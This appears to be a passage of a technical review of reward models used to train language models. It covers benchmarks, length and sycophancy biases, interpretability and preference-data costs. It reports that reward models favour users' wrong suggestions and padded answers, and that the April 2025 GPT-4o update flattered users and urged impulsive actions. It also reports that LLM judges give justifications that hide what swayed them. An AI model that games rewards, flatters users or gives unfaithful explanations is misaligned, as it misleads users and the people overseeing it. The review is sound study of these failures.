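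They then tested the 8-billion-parameter scalar model on new, machine-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model scored them. Forty-six crowd workers compared the highest- and lowest-scoring stories, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. The workers preferred the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. The scalar model had therefore learned something from Reddit that carries over to these stories, but not much, since the best and worst of 64 should be relatively easy to tell apart.

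### Choosing among four stories

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect of training data. Each of the 1,133 cases in its benchmark, StoryRMB, has one chosen story and three rejected ones, and a model succeeds only if it ranks the chosen story first. Eight existing reward models scored between 15% and 50%, four of them below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o reached 66.3%. An 8-billion-parameter reward model that the researchers trained on about 100,000 story pairs reached 75.0%.

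The starting model also mattered. Replacing Qwen3-8B with a Llama model of similar size and training on the same pairs gave only 61.4%. Training on writing does not guarantee high accuracy either, since WQRM, an earlier reward model for writing quality, scored 24.0%.

Language models had a large part in these labels. Four voted on the machine-written stories, then people checked the results, ranking the stories themselves only when the votes strongly disagreed. A language model also chose the winner in roughly half the training pairs, so some of the improvement may come from matching language models' preferences. But the trained reward models also did well in a test where people ranked 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. When one of these models and a rival reward model each picked a story, people had ranked the rival's pick higher in fewer than 30% of cases.

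On StoryRMB, the existing reward models also did much worse when a person wrote the chosen story and language models wrote the rejected ones. Training a policy on their scores would do little to make it write more like human authors.

### Reports and other long answers

Stories of 550 words are still short compared with a research report. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on answers averaging about 3,000 tokens. The benchmark covers question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. In mathematics, models chose between two answers, and a check of the solution determined the winner. In the other areas, they picked the best of four answers, and language models supplied the labels. GPT-4o wrote criteria for each prompt and scored the answers against them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then confirmed that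 the winner beat each of the other three.

| Model | Kind | Overall | Writing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | Scalar | 74.9 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 74.6 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 74.4 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM | Scalar | 74.4 | 81.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B-SFT-RM | Scalar | 73.9 | 83.1 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLM judge | 73.6 | 72.2 | 90.2 |
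| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 60.9 | 56.9 | 73.1 |

A scalar model with only 3 billion parameters came first, but its lead was too small to be meaningful. Its score of 87.5% on question answering also looks odd, because no model outside its own family scored above 61.1%. The two 70-billion-parameter scalar models have no such anomaly, and they scored highest on writing. On mathematics, however, most scalar models scored around 70%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can work through a solution before judging it, scored 90.2%.

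The chatbots did this well only when they saw all the answers together. When GPT-4.1 marked each answer separately, its overall score fell from 74.6% to 53.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 73.6% to 40.8%. The chatbots often gave several answers the same mark, which the benchmark counts as an error and scalar models almost never do. Smaller judges trained to compare two answers had trouble giving a usable verdict when they had to choose among four, and one of them, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, failed to give one in 69% of cases.

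Chen and colleagues object that the benchmark may be circular because language models labeled it. GPT-4o helped label it but scored only 60.9%, so it gained no obvious advantage. Still, outside mathematics, the scores measure agreement with two language models rather than with readers. The comparisons may also be fairly easy, because many of the winning responses came from large commercial models and most of the losing ones came from smaller models.

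### Where a scalar model misses errors

Huang and colleagues also planted errors in long answers to see which ones the models would catch. Gemini 2.5 wrote answers of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers made two copies of each answer, inserting false facts or harmful passages into one and similar but true or harmless passages at the same places in the other. The copies were otherwise identical, so only the insertions could make a reward model prefer one. There were 7,200 pairs.

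The scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, performed well on longer answers but caught errors near the end more often than elsewhere. GPT-4o became less accurate as the answers grew longer, and it missed more errors in the middle than at either end. The researchers inserted about one erroneous passage per 1,000 tokens, so the longest answers contained several errors, and the test doesn't show that the scalar model would find a single error in 8,000 tokens.

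Huang and colleagues suggest that the scalar model learned to give more weight to the later part of its input because both answers in a preference pair follow the same prompt, so the pair differs only after it. The network's design may also contribute, since the score is computed from the last token's hidden state. During training, an invented statistic may therefore lower the policy's reward less if it appears in a report's introduction than if it appears in the conclusion.

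In another experiment, they divided 30,000 training pairs into four groups by length and trained both kinds of model on each. Scalar models did about equally well on the long benchmark whichever group they were trained on, while generative models tended to do better after training on longer texts. Scalar models may therefore need fewer long examples, although language models also labelled these pairs.

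### Expert labels on very long texts

Chen and colleagues built LongJudgeBench, a benchmark of expert judgements on texts averaging 9,250 tokens, including research reports, scientific surveys, medical reviews and creative writing. They tested seven language models as judges but no scalar reward models, so the results show only how reliable language models are as an alternative.

The models weren't very reliable, averaging 56.4% accuracy across all settings. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material to compare against, reached 67.4%. Rubrics raised average accuracy from 54.8% to 70.8% on one set of research reports, but made practically no difference on creative writing.

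The creative writing part uses 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, so it partly repeats that test with newer models. Average accuracy was 57.8%. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7% without a rubric and 57.2% with one, while Qwen3-32B in thinking mode scored highest at 63.9%. RM-Mistral-7B scored a similar 62.6% on the full English set, though the samples differ.

Many of the judges' errors came from the order of the texts. When Chen and colleagues swapped the two texts, GPT-5.2 chose the same position again, reversing its preference, on 46.0% of the creative pairs, compared with 10.6% for Kimi-K2.6. A judge that picks the same position both times is right exactly once, which pulls its accuracy towards 50%. A scalar model scores each text separately, so order can't affect its scores.

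Accuracy fell with length on the scientific surveys and on one of the two sets of research reports, but not on creative writing.

### Why the results conflict

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) helps to explain the differences. Language models wrote four answers to each prompt in contrasting styles, then wrote four new versions of the prompt, each suited to one of the answers. A prompt might ask for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, or for an explanation to teenagers at a workshop. Choosing the right answer depends on recognising the style that the prompt calls for.

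The scalar model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B appears in most of these comparisons, so its results show how much depends on the test. (WritingPreferenceBench and RMGAP may have used an earlier version of it than the others.)

| Benchmark | Material | Choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, reasoning and safety | One of two | 93.1% |
| RewardBench 2 | Facts, mathematics, instructions and safety | Mostly one of four | 71.8% |
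| Long-form RewardBench, writing | Long texts, labels from language models | One of four | 73.8% |
| RMGAP, writing | Texts in contrasting styles | One of four | 40.9% |
| StoryRMB | Stories, labels from language models and people | One of four | 31.0% |
| WritingPreferenceBench, English | Creative texts, labels from trained annotators | One of two | 53.1% |

The gap between 73.8% and 31.0% probably comes from the candidate texts. The format can't explain it, because both scores come from picking one text out of four. Weaker models wrote most of the losing texts in Long-form RewardBench, whereas StoryRMB took its machine-written stories from four strong models. This fits the suspicion that scalar models struggle to tell strong answers apart, but doesn't prove it, because the labels and tasks also differ.

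The format does matter when comparing other rows. In RMGAP's writing section, the best scalar model was right on 67.7% of pairs but picked the best of four responses only 45.2% of the time. The strongest generative method in the main comparison scored 62.4% on pairs and 36.9% on best of four. A score of 50% on StoryRMB is twice what guessing would give, while 52.7% on WritingPreferenceBench is barely better than guessing.

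Training data explains much of the remaining difference in accuracy. The scalar models that did well on LitBench and StoryRMB were trained on stories like those in the test, while most of those that did poorly were not. Scalar models could evidently match or beat other judges when their training pairs resembled the task, even though they output only a single number.

A reward model's accuracy also depends on whose preferences the labels record, because Reddit voters, trained annotators and language models prefer different things. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six public reward models on several benchmarks. UltraRM-13B, an older scalar model, had the highest score of the six on LitBench, at 69.8%, ahead of the reasoning judge RM-R1-14B at 65.1%. On RewardBench 2, RM-R1-14B scored 65.3% and UltraRM-13B only 53.1%. Both scored about 59% on a third benchmark, which tests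 writing quality.

The benchmarks also differ in which shortcuts a reward model could use to score well. LitBench balances length, while WritingPreferenceBench removes obvious errors but controls length only loosely. Long-form RewardBench neither balances length nor removes obvious errors, and the winning texts in its writing section average 2,779 tokens, against 2,090 for the losing ones. Extra detail can make a report better, but a model that simply favours longer texts would also score higher because of this difference.

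### What pairwise accuracy leaves unmeasured

Accuracy measures only whether the model scores the preferred answer higher, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap. An accuracy of 78% also means little without knowing how often a careful human reader would agree with the same labels. If readers agree with them 80% of the time, the model has almost nothing left to learn from such data, but if they agree 95% of the time, it still has a good deal to learn.

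The test pairs are also fixed, while a policy in training keeps producing new kinds of answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training. Accuracy can still help predict results after training when the test pairs resemble what developers want from the policy. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* reports that accuracy on human preference data was the best predictor of how much people liked the trained model, and Malik and colleagues report a high correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and later performance.

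For stories, the link between a judge's accuracy on fixed pairs and the quality of policies trained with it looks weaker. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs than their verdict-only judges, but policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached higher peak quality in seven of eight matched comparisons. A language model trained on Reddit votes assessed that quality, and a limited follow-up with a different model as assessor was inconclusive.

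A reward model may also make a correct choice based on the wrong feature. It could score the better of two reports higher because of the report's evidence, confident tone or length, and the model's accuracy would be the same in each case.

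## What a score reveals about its reasons

Suppose a reward model gives one research report 2.4 and another 1.9. Anyone with the model's weights can recompute both scores and follow every multiplication behind them. But the thousands of intermediate numbers don't correspond to anything a reader would recognise, such as evidence, structure or tone, so they can't tell from the calculation why the first report scored higher.

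A developer might want to know a reward model's criteria, meaning the features that raise or lower its scores in general, or why it gave one answer a particular score, or how it will score new kinds of answer. For example, a developer may know that a model tends to give longer reports higher scores. That isn't enough to conclude that a particular report scored 2.4 because of its length, since the report may also have better sources. It also isn't enough to predict how the model will score 10,000-word reports when the policy starts writing them, if the training pairs contained none. Reinforcement learning depends most on predicting scores for new kinds of answer, because the policy keeps moving towards answers unlike those in the training pairs.

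### Length and other surface features

Length is the best-known shortcut. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) summarizes the early finding by Singhal and colleagues that reward models often score long answers highly whether or not they are helpful. The paper also tests for biases involving paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type.

Longer reports are often better, which makes a reward model's bias toward length hard to measure. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using school mathematics, where padding a solution doesn't make it wrong. For each problem, a language model wrote a wrong solution (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). The researchers then counted how often each of five reward models scored each correct version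 above the wrong solution. A model without length bias would do so equally often for both versions.

The oldest of the five models, built on a small network called DeBERTa, did no better than chance with the short correct solutions but much better with the padded ones. Several newer models had the opposite bias and did worse with the padded ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

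The direction of the length bias depends on the test. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the newer models, penalised padding in mathematics, but its scores on RewardBench 2 rose with length, with a rank correlation of 0.27 compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Some of that correlation may be justified, since the longer answers may also be better.

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the length bias from inside the network. They averaged the final hidden states for padded solutions, subtracted the average for short ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that roughly represents verbosity. Before the head computes the score, they subtract the part of the hidden state h that lies along p:

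h_new = h − (p · h) p

This narrowed the gaps between short and padded solutions, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same method reduced a bias against hedging, which had lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average when a correct answer began with words such as "I'm not entirely sure". Such a bias would reward the policy for sounding certain when it writes advice or a report on an unsettled question.

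Most of these tests used questions with known answers, as the researchers acknowledge, but one used 2,400 prompts from real chatbot users. The researchers measured how typical each answer was of one language model's writing rather than other models', and all five reward models' scores correlated with this measure. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but for some language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. A policy could therefore gain a little reward by imitating a familiar style.

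### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Fein and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that reward models often scored answers that agreed with the user above correct ones. To test newer models, they added a suggested answer to the user's question and recorded how often the reward model favoured it. They used only questions where the model had scored the right answer highest without a suggestion.

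| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |

The newer models did better, but even the best one favoured the user's mistake about a quarter of the time on questions it could answer. Sycophancy doesn't explain every failure. DeBERTa also switched away from the right answer 40% of the time when the suggestion was correct, so extra text in the question seems to disrupt its scores in other ways.

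Subtracting a direction couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions here without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. The researchers conclude that the hidden state doesn't separate agreement from signals the model needs.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimising for reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting policy's high-scoring answers. But a chatbot's sycophancy doesn't prove that its reward model favours sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds that language models also change their answers to match other sources, especially those described as reliable. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, the models followed the outside source more often. Some sycophancy may therefore come from a general tendency to use whatever is in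 the prompt and to give the user's opinion too much weight.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

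OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account. Training used several reward signals, whose relative weights shaped the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

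This is weak evidence against scalar reward models. OpenAI doesn't say what kind of model supplied the primary signal, and it says that signal restrained sycophancy. Each thumbs rating also applies to a single answer rather than a preference pair.

The episode is better evidence that knowing the criteria isn't enough to predict the result. OpenAI knew what each signal measured, but didn't foresee the effect of combining them. Its standard tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the launch process tracked sycophancy.

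### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Removing a known shortcut can cause other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. In some runs, they deducted 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. This made the answers shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and the policy answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. In runs without the deduction, its expressed confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The deduction didn't change accuracy on a multiple-choice test, so the damage wouldn't have been visible from that test alone.

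The researchers also prove that testers can't tell from scores on a fixed set of answers whether a correction removed a bias, shifted the policy towards another bias or went too far. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. A correction may work perfectly on those answers but badly on the ones the policy writes after training on the corrected reward. Testers can distinguish these outcomes by testing answers from the retrained policies and tracking several features at once. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed included such evidence. The proof also covers rewards from generative judges and rubrics, so it is more about learned rewards in general than about the scalar format.

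### Splitting the score among the network's parts

A scalar head is in some ways easier to analyse than a text generator. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, points out that a scalar head has only one output number to explain, while a text generator has a probability for each of some 50,000 tokens. Every preference pair also provides a ready-made comparison, and the head's weights determine which direction in the hidden state affects the score.

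The analysis relies on the way a transformer, the type of network used in these models, builds its hidden state by addition. It starts with a list of numbers for the last token. Each layer then adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of an MLP block, which processes the result further. Multiplying each of these outputs by the head's weights splits the score into parts:

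r = w · h_0 + Σ (w · a_l + w · m_l) + b

Here h_0 is the starting list, a_l and m_l are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in layer l, and w and b are the head's weights and constant. The parts add up exactly to the score if we treat the rescaling step just before the head as part of w. A network with 32 layers has 64 of these blocks, and each contributes a definite number of points to the score.

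Nadaf applied this to ArmoRM and to a Skywork model with a single score. In both, the last MLP block was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of every 200 pairs tested. To test whether the largest contributors also had the largest effect on the score, Nadaf recorded each block's output on the worse answer of a pair, inserted it while the network processed the better answer, and measured the change in score. On one pair, the Skywork model's last three MLP blocks contributed the most, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. Swapping their outputs had almost no effect, while swapping the outputs of the first and second MLP blocks changed the score by 30.31 and 11.53 points, respectively.

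A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the blocks fall in the same order whether ranked by contribution or by effect. The average was −0.256 for the Skywork model and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Each average covers only three pairs, with individual results from −0.445 to 0.125, so the exact averages mean little. But none of the six results is evidence that a block's share of the score is a good guide to its effect.

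Nadaf's explanation is that every later block depends on the early ones, while other paths through the network can compensate for a change to a late block. This can't fully explain the result for the last MLP block, which has no blocks after it. Swapping its output would have little effect if the block added about the same amount to both answers' scores. Its large contribution then wouldn't explain why one answer scored higher.

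Even if this method worked perfectly, it would only identify parts of the network, and knowing that a report's score came from the MLP block in layer 31 doesn't help a writer improve the report. Nadaf therefore also looked for directions in the hidden state that represent concepts. In the Skywork model, adding a direction for confidence raised the score, but adding one for hedging raised it nearly as much. Since hedging is close to the opposite of confidence, the directions probably capture something besides the concepts they are named after.

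### Scoring every one-token answer

Researchers can also study a reward model from the outside, by choosing answers and recording their scores. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply. That meant about 128,000 answers for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

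The ten models often disagreed, even though nine of them ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench. In a related test, each model scored more than 7,000 people, things and concepts as candidates for the greatest ever. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and ArmoRM's top item was the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The average rank correlation was 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the votes on a website where people compare the same items.

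Some of the criteria seem to come from the underlying language model rather than the preference data. Reward models built on the same language model ranked words somewhat more alike than their RewardBench positions would predict. Common words also tended to score higher. When the prompt was a request for the worst thing ever, this held in eight of the ten models even after the researchers controlled for each word's sentiment. They suggest this bias may contribute to the generic prose of many chatbots.

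The method also exposed a bias that few developers would have thought to test for. Voters on the website ranked "Black people" around 203rd, but the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The researchers suspect that training against harmful content made the models penalise mentions of certain groups, whatever the context.

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers, so scoring every possible answer is practical only for single tokens. For longer answers, the researchers used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. On the smallest model, the algorithm found that "LIFE." with two asterisks in front scored 9.4 on the "greatest thing" prompt. The best single token, "LOVE", scored 4.6. Such searches can expose odd preferences, but they can't give a full picture of how a model scores 3,000-word reports.

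### Features with names

A single entry in a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning, because the network spreads each concept over many entries. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that is meant to undo this by re-expressing the hidden state in terms of a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The aim is for each feature to represent one recognisable thing.

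Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one into a reward model called SARM. Their autoencoder takes the hidden state x from halfway up a language model and computes

z = TopK(W (x − c))

where W and c are learned, and TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. They first trained it on ordinary text, so that a second set of weights could reconstruct x from z as accurately as possible. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers there are 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active. The researchers then froze the autoencoder, discarded the upper half of the language model, and trained the lower half and a linear head on about 80,000 preference pairs. The score is a weighted sum of the active features:

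r = Σ w_i z_i

Unlike ArmoRM, which requires explicit ratings for its attributes, SARM requires only preference pairs. GPT-4o names SARM's features afterwards by reading passages that activate each feature and describing what they have in common. It named one feature with a positive weight "Ethical considerations" and one with a negative weight "Harmful actions and advice".

Each feature has its own weight, which a developer can adjust without retraining the model. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of the feature most closely associated with safety, scores for good answers to safety prompts rose, while other scores hardly moved. They report this for only one feature. The added structure didn't reduce SARM's accuracy. SARM scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for a single-score Skywork model nearly twice its size and 68.4% for a version of SARM that replaced the trained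 autoencoder with random starting weights.

The features' names are less convincing. The passages for "Ethical considerations" include the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Another positive feature, "Calculations and programming", describes a topic, so it could help explain why a maths answer scores higher than a poem, but not why one maths answer scores higher than another. Features may also depend on the details of the method. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the differences between preferred and rejected answers, and had difficulty reproducing the features an earlier team reported, whichever settings it tried.

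Reward models built from several specialised sub-networks, called experts, raise a similar problem. Developers often describe an expert by the prompts it receives. *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't show how the expert judges answers. An expert for medical prompts might reward caution, jargon or brevity. The paper proposes describing each expert by the pairs in which its contribution differs most between the chosen and rejected answers.

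### Testing an explanation by changing the answer

If friendliness explains why one answer scored higher than another, making the lower-scoring answer friendlier should raise its score, and making the higher-scoring one less friendly should lower it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this test. A language model reads two answers, knowing which scored higher, and suggests features that might account for the difference. A second language model adds a suggested feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The reward model then scores both rewrites, and the explanation passes only if both scores move in the expected direction.

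The researchers first trained small language models to imitate explanations by GPT-4o, then trained them further to prefer explanations that had passed the test to ones that had failed. They evaluated them on 300 new pairs with three explanations each. These are the percentages that passed both halves of the test:

| Reward model explained | Attributes from a fixed list | GPT-4o | Best trained explainer |
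|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21.1 | 35.6 | 48.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1 | 35.0 | 41.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2 | 38.1 | 45.3 |

Training helped in every case, but more than half of the explanations still failed. If the rewrites moved the scores up or down at random, a quarter would pass, so GPT-4o's results are only modestly better than chance. Some failures may come from the rewriting, which can introduce other changes or fail to make the intended one. The test also checks only the direction of each score change, so a feature that accounts for a tiny part of the difference can pass.

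Explanations did much better on a weaker test, which measured whether they were enough to identify the answer the reward model had scored higher. For FsfairX, the best explainer's explanations identified that answer 91.6% of the time, but only 48.4% of them passed the rewriting test. A feature can distinguish the two answers without having caused the difference in score. The explainer also had access to the reward model's choice when it wrote the explanation.

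Even so, the method found patterns a developer could act on. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six ways an answer might gain points without improving. They include padding, polishing the wording, repeating the user's details back to them and adding precise-looking uncertainty ranges, all of which could easily appear in a research report.

To correct such biases, the researchers added the features to rejected answers and trained the reward models to keep scoring those answers lower. On a benchmark of reward-hacking tricks, RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the known shortcuts accounted for only 2.5 points of the gain. The argument of Lamparth and colleagues implies that these fixed tests also can't show whether a policy trained on the corrected model would find other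 shortcuts.

### Whether written reasons are the real ones

A judge that explains its verdict in writing could make all this work unnecessary, but only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that the stated reasons are the ones that determined the verdict.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, argue that nobody can check this directly, because it would require control over everything in the text that might affect the judge. They propose a more practical test. Keep the texts the same and change something that shouldn't matter, such as a label showing who wrote them. The judge passes if

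P(verdict | texts, label) = P(verdict | texts)

and if measurable properties of its explanation also stay the same. The researchers used 1,000 summaries, some from language models and some from older programs that copy sentences out of the source. They showed judges the summaries with true labels, swapped labels, meaningless badges or no labels at all, and found that explanations often shifted to fit the labels. The judges did markedly better when they had to write down evidence for each criterion first, and then score the summaries from those notes without changing them. Passing the test doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, however, since a judge could ignore labels and still leave out the effect of length.

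The problem extends to creative writing. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached irrelevant dates to pairs of answers, including stories from LitBench. GPT-4o chose the first story 16 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950 than when the labels were swapped. For Gemini the difference was 4 points. The judges also chose an answer more often when its label said a human wrote it than when the label named a language model. None of their justifications mentioned a label as a reason. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also found that judges rarely acknowledged the labels' influence. Labels shifted its judges' verdicts more on LitBench than on factual explanations, but the justifications mentioned the labels even less often on LitBench.

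A correct verdict doesn't guarantee sound reasons either. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes judges that pick the better answer while citing false evidence, overlooking an important issue or contradicting their own assessment. Training that rewards only the verdict can't discourage this. The paper instead trains the judge to prefer the better-supported justification when comparing ones with equally correct verdicts. Judges trained this way were also less sensitive to the order of the answers. Their accuracy, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped, rose by up to 14.8 points.

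Written reasons have an advantage over a bare score such as 1.9 because a reader can check them against the text. If a judge marks a report down for having no sources and the report cites twenty, the mistake is obvious. But even a true criticism may not have influenced the verdict. To find out, one would have to add sources to a report that lacks them and see whether the verdict changes. He and colleagues used the same test on scalar models.

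## How much preference data is needed, and why it ages

The amount of preference data needed to train a scalar reward model varies enormously, though critics complain that it is too much. NVIDIA researchers trained good reward models on about 10,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, while the largest collection described below has 40 million. The cost of a pair also varies widely, and labels become less useful as the policy improves.

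### Why developers collect comparisons

Ratings depend on each rater's scale. If one labeler gives 7 out of 10 to the kind of report that another gives 5, their combined ratings contain a 2-point difference unrelated to the reports. A comparison avoids this because one person judges both answers by the same standard. The psychologist Louis Thurstone also observed in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they assign either one an absolute value.

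In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested pairwise comparisons against rubric scores on legal work. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour, with instructions to make each answer excellent, good or intermediate. Fifty-one lawyers then either compared the answers in pairs or scored them one at a time with an expert-written rubric. Comparisons favoured the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

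This supports comparisons over detailed rubrics, but it doesn't test the simplest alternative, a plain mark out of ten. Length also complicates the result because the better versions were usually longer. The researchers collected new comparisons in which the weaker answer was longer, and estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Some of this association may be legitimate, since a thorough memo covers more cases. But 1.9 minutes is very little time to compare two legal documents, and the researchers acknowledge that the lawyers may have relied on shortcuts such as favouring the longer one.

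### What long answers add to the cost

Comparing ordinary chatbot answers is cheap. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report that each pair took their annotators 10 seconds to five minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70.

Research reports take far longer to read than summaries. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, paid five experts an average of $31 an hour to rank computer-science reports three at a time, and each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes. A ranking of three contains three pairs, so each pair cost about $8. Scarcer experts cost more. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark that includes long free-form answers, offered its expert annotators $250 an hour. At that rate and the same reading speed, each pair of reports would cost about $66. Across these two rates, collecting as many comparisons of reports as Stiennon and colleagues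 collected of summaries would cost between $500,000 and $4.3 million.

Experts often disagree about long answers, though not always more than people do about short ones. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another 73% of the time on summaries shorter than 48 tokens. The experts who ranked computer-science reports agreed 55.0% of the time, with ties allowed. But Hwang and colleagues list three other studies of long reports in which agreement was between 68% and 84%.

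Expert agreement also varies by subject. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and any two agreed 71.4% of the time on average. Chance-corrected agreement was about 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts.

The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on these labels, which would put its own model, at 65.7%, close to the limit. But if the test labels are majority verdicts, the bound holds only if the experts always agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest. If each expert instead picked the better report 83% of the time on every pair, two experts would still agree about 71% of the time, but a model that always picked the better report would match the majority of three experts on 92% of pairs. In both cases, the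 experts would be unanimous on about 57% of pairs, close to the 57.8% observed, so we can't tell from the agreement figures which assumption is right. The real limit could be anywhere between 71% and 92%.

### From thousands of pairs to millions

Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons in 2020, after thousands of hours of labeling. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs, or 200,000 to 1.2 million in total. Meta collected over a million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023).

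More comparisons improve a reward model's accuracy, but slowly. In the summarisation project, each doubling of the data between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the network raised it by about 1.8. If the trend had continued, another 5 points would have taken about 1.5 million comparisons, roughly 23 times the 64,000.

That estimate assumes constant label quality, but LitBench's filtered story pairs worked better than a million unfiltered ones. Liu and colleagues, who gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources, found the same on a larger scale. In an early version of their dataset, adding 12 million pairs with their original labels brought almost no improvement. Training on all the popular public datasets together gave a slightly lower average score (68.9) than training on the best one alone (69.4).

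The researchers therefore divided the checking between people and machines. People carefully labeled a small set, using search engines and language models to check facts and code. The researchers then tested a reward model on these labels. For each pair it got wrong or predicted with low confidence, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Language models labeled the new pairs, given similar examples with human labels, and the researchers retrained the reward model on them. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

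The researchers checked the remaining pairs automatically. They trained a second reward model only on the human-verified labels, and kept a pair if this model and either the main reward model or the language models agreed with its label. That left 26 million pairs. Fewer than 20 annotators had together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which implies roughly 100,000 human labels, or 0.4% of the final set.

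Trained on about 290,000 of the curated pairs, a small share of the total, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model outscored the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with the finished 8-billion-parameter model also raised a Llama policy's average on four chatbot benchmarks from 33.2 to 40.9, while an older Skywork model of the same size lowered the average to 31.6.

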